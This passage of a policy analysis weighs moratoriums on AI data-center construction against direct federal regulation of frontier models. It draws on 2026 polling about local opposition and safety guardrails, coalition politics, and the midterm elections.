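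This argument is good over ten years but weaker over two. Purser cites a forecast that data-center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. OpenAI alone has planned more than eight gigawatts for Stargate. The Gulf states could build faster if American companies needed them to, but they could not quickly replace everything planned in the United States. The export ban would also slow them for as long as the best chips came from American companies.

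If governments have influence over a data center because it is in their territory, that supports bargaining for safety conditions as much as it supports leaving data centers alone. In that case, governments should use their influence while the developer still needs approvals or incentives from them.

### Regulating models directly

Purser argues that Congress should "simply govern the actual technology". It could tighten export controls on chips, protect employees who report dangers, and fund a federal institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models. A law like that would cover a model wherever the developer trained it, and township boards would not have to consider risks such as biological weapons.

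Brookings also considers moratoriums a poor substitute for oversight, but it mostly means oversight of the buildings. It recommends more transparency, agreements that benefit the community, and protection for electricity customers. A data center could meet all these recommendations and still be used to train an untested model.

The public would support rules on models. In a poll reported by Oregon's public broadcaster (OPB, 2026), 89% of the state's voters wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models. A temporary halt to AI data centers had 66% support, including 51% of Republicans, so voters evidently don't see the two as alternatives. Most voters also don't want states to wait for Congress. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, half of voters wanted states to act until Congress does, another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely,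 and 16% would bar state laws.

The usual objection to direct regulation is that Congress has had years to pass it and hasn't. Shakeel Hashim made a version of this argument in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, written soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. He called it "optimistic, if not naive" to rely on expert-designed rules with real force, and suggested that public anger about AI might be the only way to get catastrophic risks considered at all. By November, he was much more hopeful about Congress.

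### Would local opponents accept a safety deal?

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on something close to the deal. It asked about a data center in their own community, first with no rules about AI and then with "safety guardrails". The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports much lower opposition with the guardrails. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked about a deal with purely local terms in its *Data Center National Polling* (2026).

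| Offer | Would allow it | Would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Local data center with no AI-specific rules (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 57% |
| The same data center with AI safety guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | 47% | 38% |
| Data center that discloses its electricity use, pays for its grid infrastructure and goes through public review (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 58% | 24% |

The AI Policy Institute describes the second result as majority support, but 47% is not a majority. The larger problem is that "safety guardrails" sounds good to almost everyone. A voter who likes the phrase may feel differently about a real contract under which OpenAI sends the state an annual audit report and construction begins. The ARI result has a similar weakness, and it came from a question about "a proposed data center", not necessarily one nearby, so the 11-point gap doesn't prove that local terms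 are more popular than AI terms.

Polls about why people oppose data centers are less encouraging. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed. When Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Only 14% mentioned dislike or distrust of AI, and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. An analysis from Harvard's Salata Institute found that the expected effect on local quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor measured, including electricity prices.

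The timing also suggests that people are reacting to the buildings more than to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while opinions about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers. If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition, that gap should have been much wider.

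Other researchers found that AI matters a good deal to how people view data centers. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a poll by ITIF, a technology think tank, and the research firm Public First. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 18 points when data centers were for things like online banking and video streaming, but opponents led by two points when they were for training AI models. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits, but judge a data center as part of the AI industry.

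Only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). The firm concluded that opposition stems mainly from wider concerns about "AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

These findings are compatible. People accept noise and traffic from something they want, such as a hospital. Someone who sees no benefit in AI has no reason to put up with a data center, and can sincerely cite water use when a pollster asks why they object. The comparison with online banking is the best evidence that the purpose matters, because the data centers used for banking and AI are much the same.

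However, people can dislike AI without wanting frontier models tested. Annenberg asked about AI's effects in 13 areas, and people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon wouldn't address any of these concerns. Most residents probably don't share safety advocates' concerns.

Many residents also wouldn't believe the promise. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) describes an online focus group that the center-left think tank Third Way held with 100 swing voters. Most were open to data centers if their communities received the promised benefits, but they didn't trust companies or government to deliver. Sagatelova and Becker think this distrust matters more than feelings about AI, although a focus group can't establish that. Residents would probably distrust a pledge from OpenAI to "develop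 AI safely" as much as a pledge to create jobs, though they might trust an independent auditor more.

Some opponents would not accept any deal. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), people who didn't already support a local data center named the tax rebate that would change their minds. The median was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

A safety condition offered by itself would therefore win over few local opponents. It has a better chance as part of a package that also protects water supplies and electricity bills. For the package to work, residents would only have to tolerate the safety condition, and the Oregon poll suggests that most would like it.

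### Would a deal split the coalition?

Safety advocates have less influence in the movement against data centers than environmental groups and unions. Hashim calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Environmental and labor groups have more members and more lobbyists, so when the coalition has to drop a demand, it will probably drop a safety demand.

The moratorium bill's publicity has shifted in the direction Hashim predicted. In March, the sponsors said they wanted to stop AI products that threaten "the future of humanity". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her office's press release kept most of that sentence but replaced those words with "long-term economic and social stability". A press release is limited evidence, and she still spoke of "existential harm".

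A separate deal could make the relationship worse. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has already accused safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer. If a safety group negotiated an audit for a campus that residents were still trying to stop, the deal would support his accusation. The residents would lose an ally, and the developer could tell the zoning board that even people who worry about AI had approved the project.

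A reader of Purser's essay argued the opposite, that a bill that takes environmental and job concerns seriously may get people with those concerns to listen to arguments about AI risk for the first time. Political coalitions often contain groups that dislike each other. The campaign to build more housing, for example, includes both property developers and socialists. The reader seems right about persuasion, but safety advocates would have to accept the coalition's priorities for quite a while before getting much in return.

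The AI Pact, a pledge for candidates in the 2026 midterms, was an attempt to find terms that most of the coalition could accept. An offshoot of a group that opposes money in politics wrote it after talking with AI safety groups and others, and a progressive political committee paid for it. Its five promises include support for mandatory safety reviews of AI models, an "AI dividend" for workers, and the right to sue over harm caused by models. Signers also promise to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centers.

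The pact doesn't call for a moratorium because its founders wanted a minimum that candidates with close ties to labor could sign, and several unions support data-center construction. More than 15 candidates signed, all Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent who ran for the Senate in Nebraska and said a time-out "doesn't seem like a horrible thing".

The pact shows that candidates will promise both safety reviews and limits on data centers. But it doesn't make one a condition of the other, and its ban on tax breaks would remove one of the main incentives a state could offer in exchange for safety commitments. Gina Hinojosa signed the pact while running for governor of Texas, and Democrats won that race. If she keeps the promise, Texas will have no data-center tax break to exchange for an audit, though it could still attach terms to grid connections if the legislature agreed. Illinois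 has a similar problem because Governor JB Pritzker has already revoked the state's tax breaks, according to Axios.

Osborn's race also shows how much the allies can differ. According to Gage, the Public First network of super PACs supported the Republican who beat him, Senator Pete Ricketts. Public First was founded to elect candidates who favor AI safety, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. So money from the safety side helped defeat the only signer from outside the Democratic Party. Public First had good reason to want Republican allies in Congress, but a local organizer might understandably not trust the next safety group that offers to help.

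Safety advocates can avoid the worst of this by not negotiating alone. If residents are already bargaining, advocates can ask them to include a disclosure or audit term. If residents are determined to stop a project and have a good chance of succeeding, a safety group has little to gain from offering the developer a deal that could save it.

### How much time would a halt buy?

Local opposition has stopped a fair number of data-center projects. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) counts at least 88 cancellations since 2021, and the National Security Institute estimates that stalled or blocked projects are worth more than $100 billion. Neither figure measures how much computing power the country lost, because a company that cancels one project can start another.

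Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because a halt doesn't slow a project that is already waiting for electrical equipment. In the spring, almost half of the data-center projects planned for 2026 were heading for delay or cancellation, partly because of shortages of this equipment, according to a Bloomberg report that Transformer cites.

If half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, a one-year national halt on construction that stopped all growth in computing power would set developers back roughly six months. The real delay would probably be shorter, since companies could put newer chips in existing buildings. They could also stockpile chips and build power plants during the halt, then catch up quickly when it ended.

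AI's growing role in AI research makes the estimate less certain. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. At that pace, a six-month delay would hold back as much progress as a year's delay used to. But if AI systems can find better methods using the computers a company already has, a ban on new buildings would slow progress less.

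Six months would be valuable if someone used it well. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and possible presidential candidate, told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was talking about energy, but the question also applies to safety research. The bill partially answers it by making the halt last until Congress acts. But Hashim points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". Congress could therefore end the halt with a very weak law.

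The halt might be more useful as pressure on companies than as delay. By the earlier estimate, each month's delay costs a company about $130 million for a one-gigawatt campus. Holding up eight gigawatts would cost about $1 billion a month, while giving evaluators access to a company's models might cost $50 million a year. A company facing those costs would have a strong reason to ask Congress for a testing law. This is the best argument for the Jacobin strategy, which would work much better if the current bill contained fewer demands.

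### What the midterms changed

In April 2026, The American Prospect (2026) wrote that the moratorium bill had "no prospect of passing" because Trump and big business opposed it. The politics have shifted since then. Brookings notes that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. He is in line to chair the committee in January. After the midterms, Irwin and colleagues thought bans on new data centers could get serious consideration for the first time.

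But a national halt is still unlikely. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates in August, none endorsed Sanders's call to stop developing the technology. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna had supported even a pause on data centers, and Khanna's covered three states. Voters aren't firmly committed either. In the survey by Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 35% supported a national ban and 20% opposed one, but 45% weren't sure. About a tenth of respondents supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county.

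A law on frontier models is much more likely to pass. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass one in the first few months of 2027, mandating testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need as few as four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. He thought Trump might sign it, because the defeat could lead him to change advisers and because AI companies were becoming less hostile to regulation.

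This prediction may be too optimistic about both Trump and the Democrats. Two days later, Irwin and colleagues described a party divided among moratoriums, community benefit agreements, audits of frontier models, and small steps such as a federal version of existing disclosure laws. One Democratic insider told them, "There is no plan." Representative Lori Trahan, however, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

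Legislators may move faster if they think AI won them their seats, even if they're wrong. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democratic victories to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, and he is probably closer to the truth, given how widely Democrats won.

For advocates working in Washington, a model-safety law is fairly clearly a better goal than a moratorium on data-center construction. A moratorium would need just as many votes, and a president who wants more data centers would have to sign it. The safety law would do more about dangerous models, and industry would fight it less. The moratorium bill is still useful to advocates as a threat, since a company that fears a halt to construction may be more willing to accept mandatory testing.

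State advocates can't count on a federal law, so they have more reason to pursue conditions. They could also combine conditions with a pause. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, called for a "conditional moratorium" during her campaign. A state could stop approving large data centers except for projects that met published terms on water, electricity bills and outside audits of the models trained there. Residents would get a pause on other projects, and developers that accepted the terms could build without waiting for Congress to agree on union labor and electricity prices.
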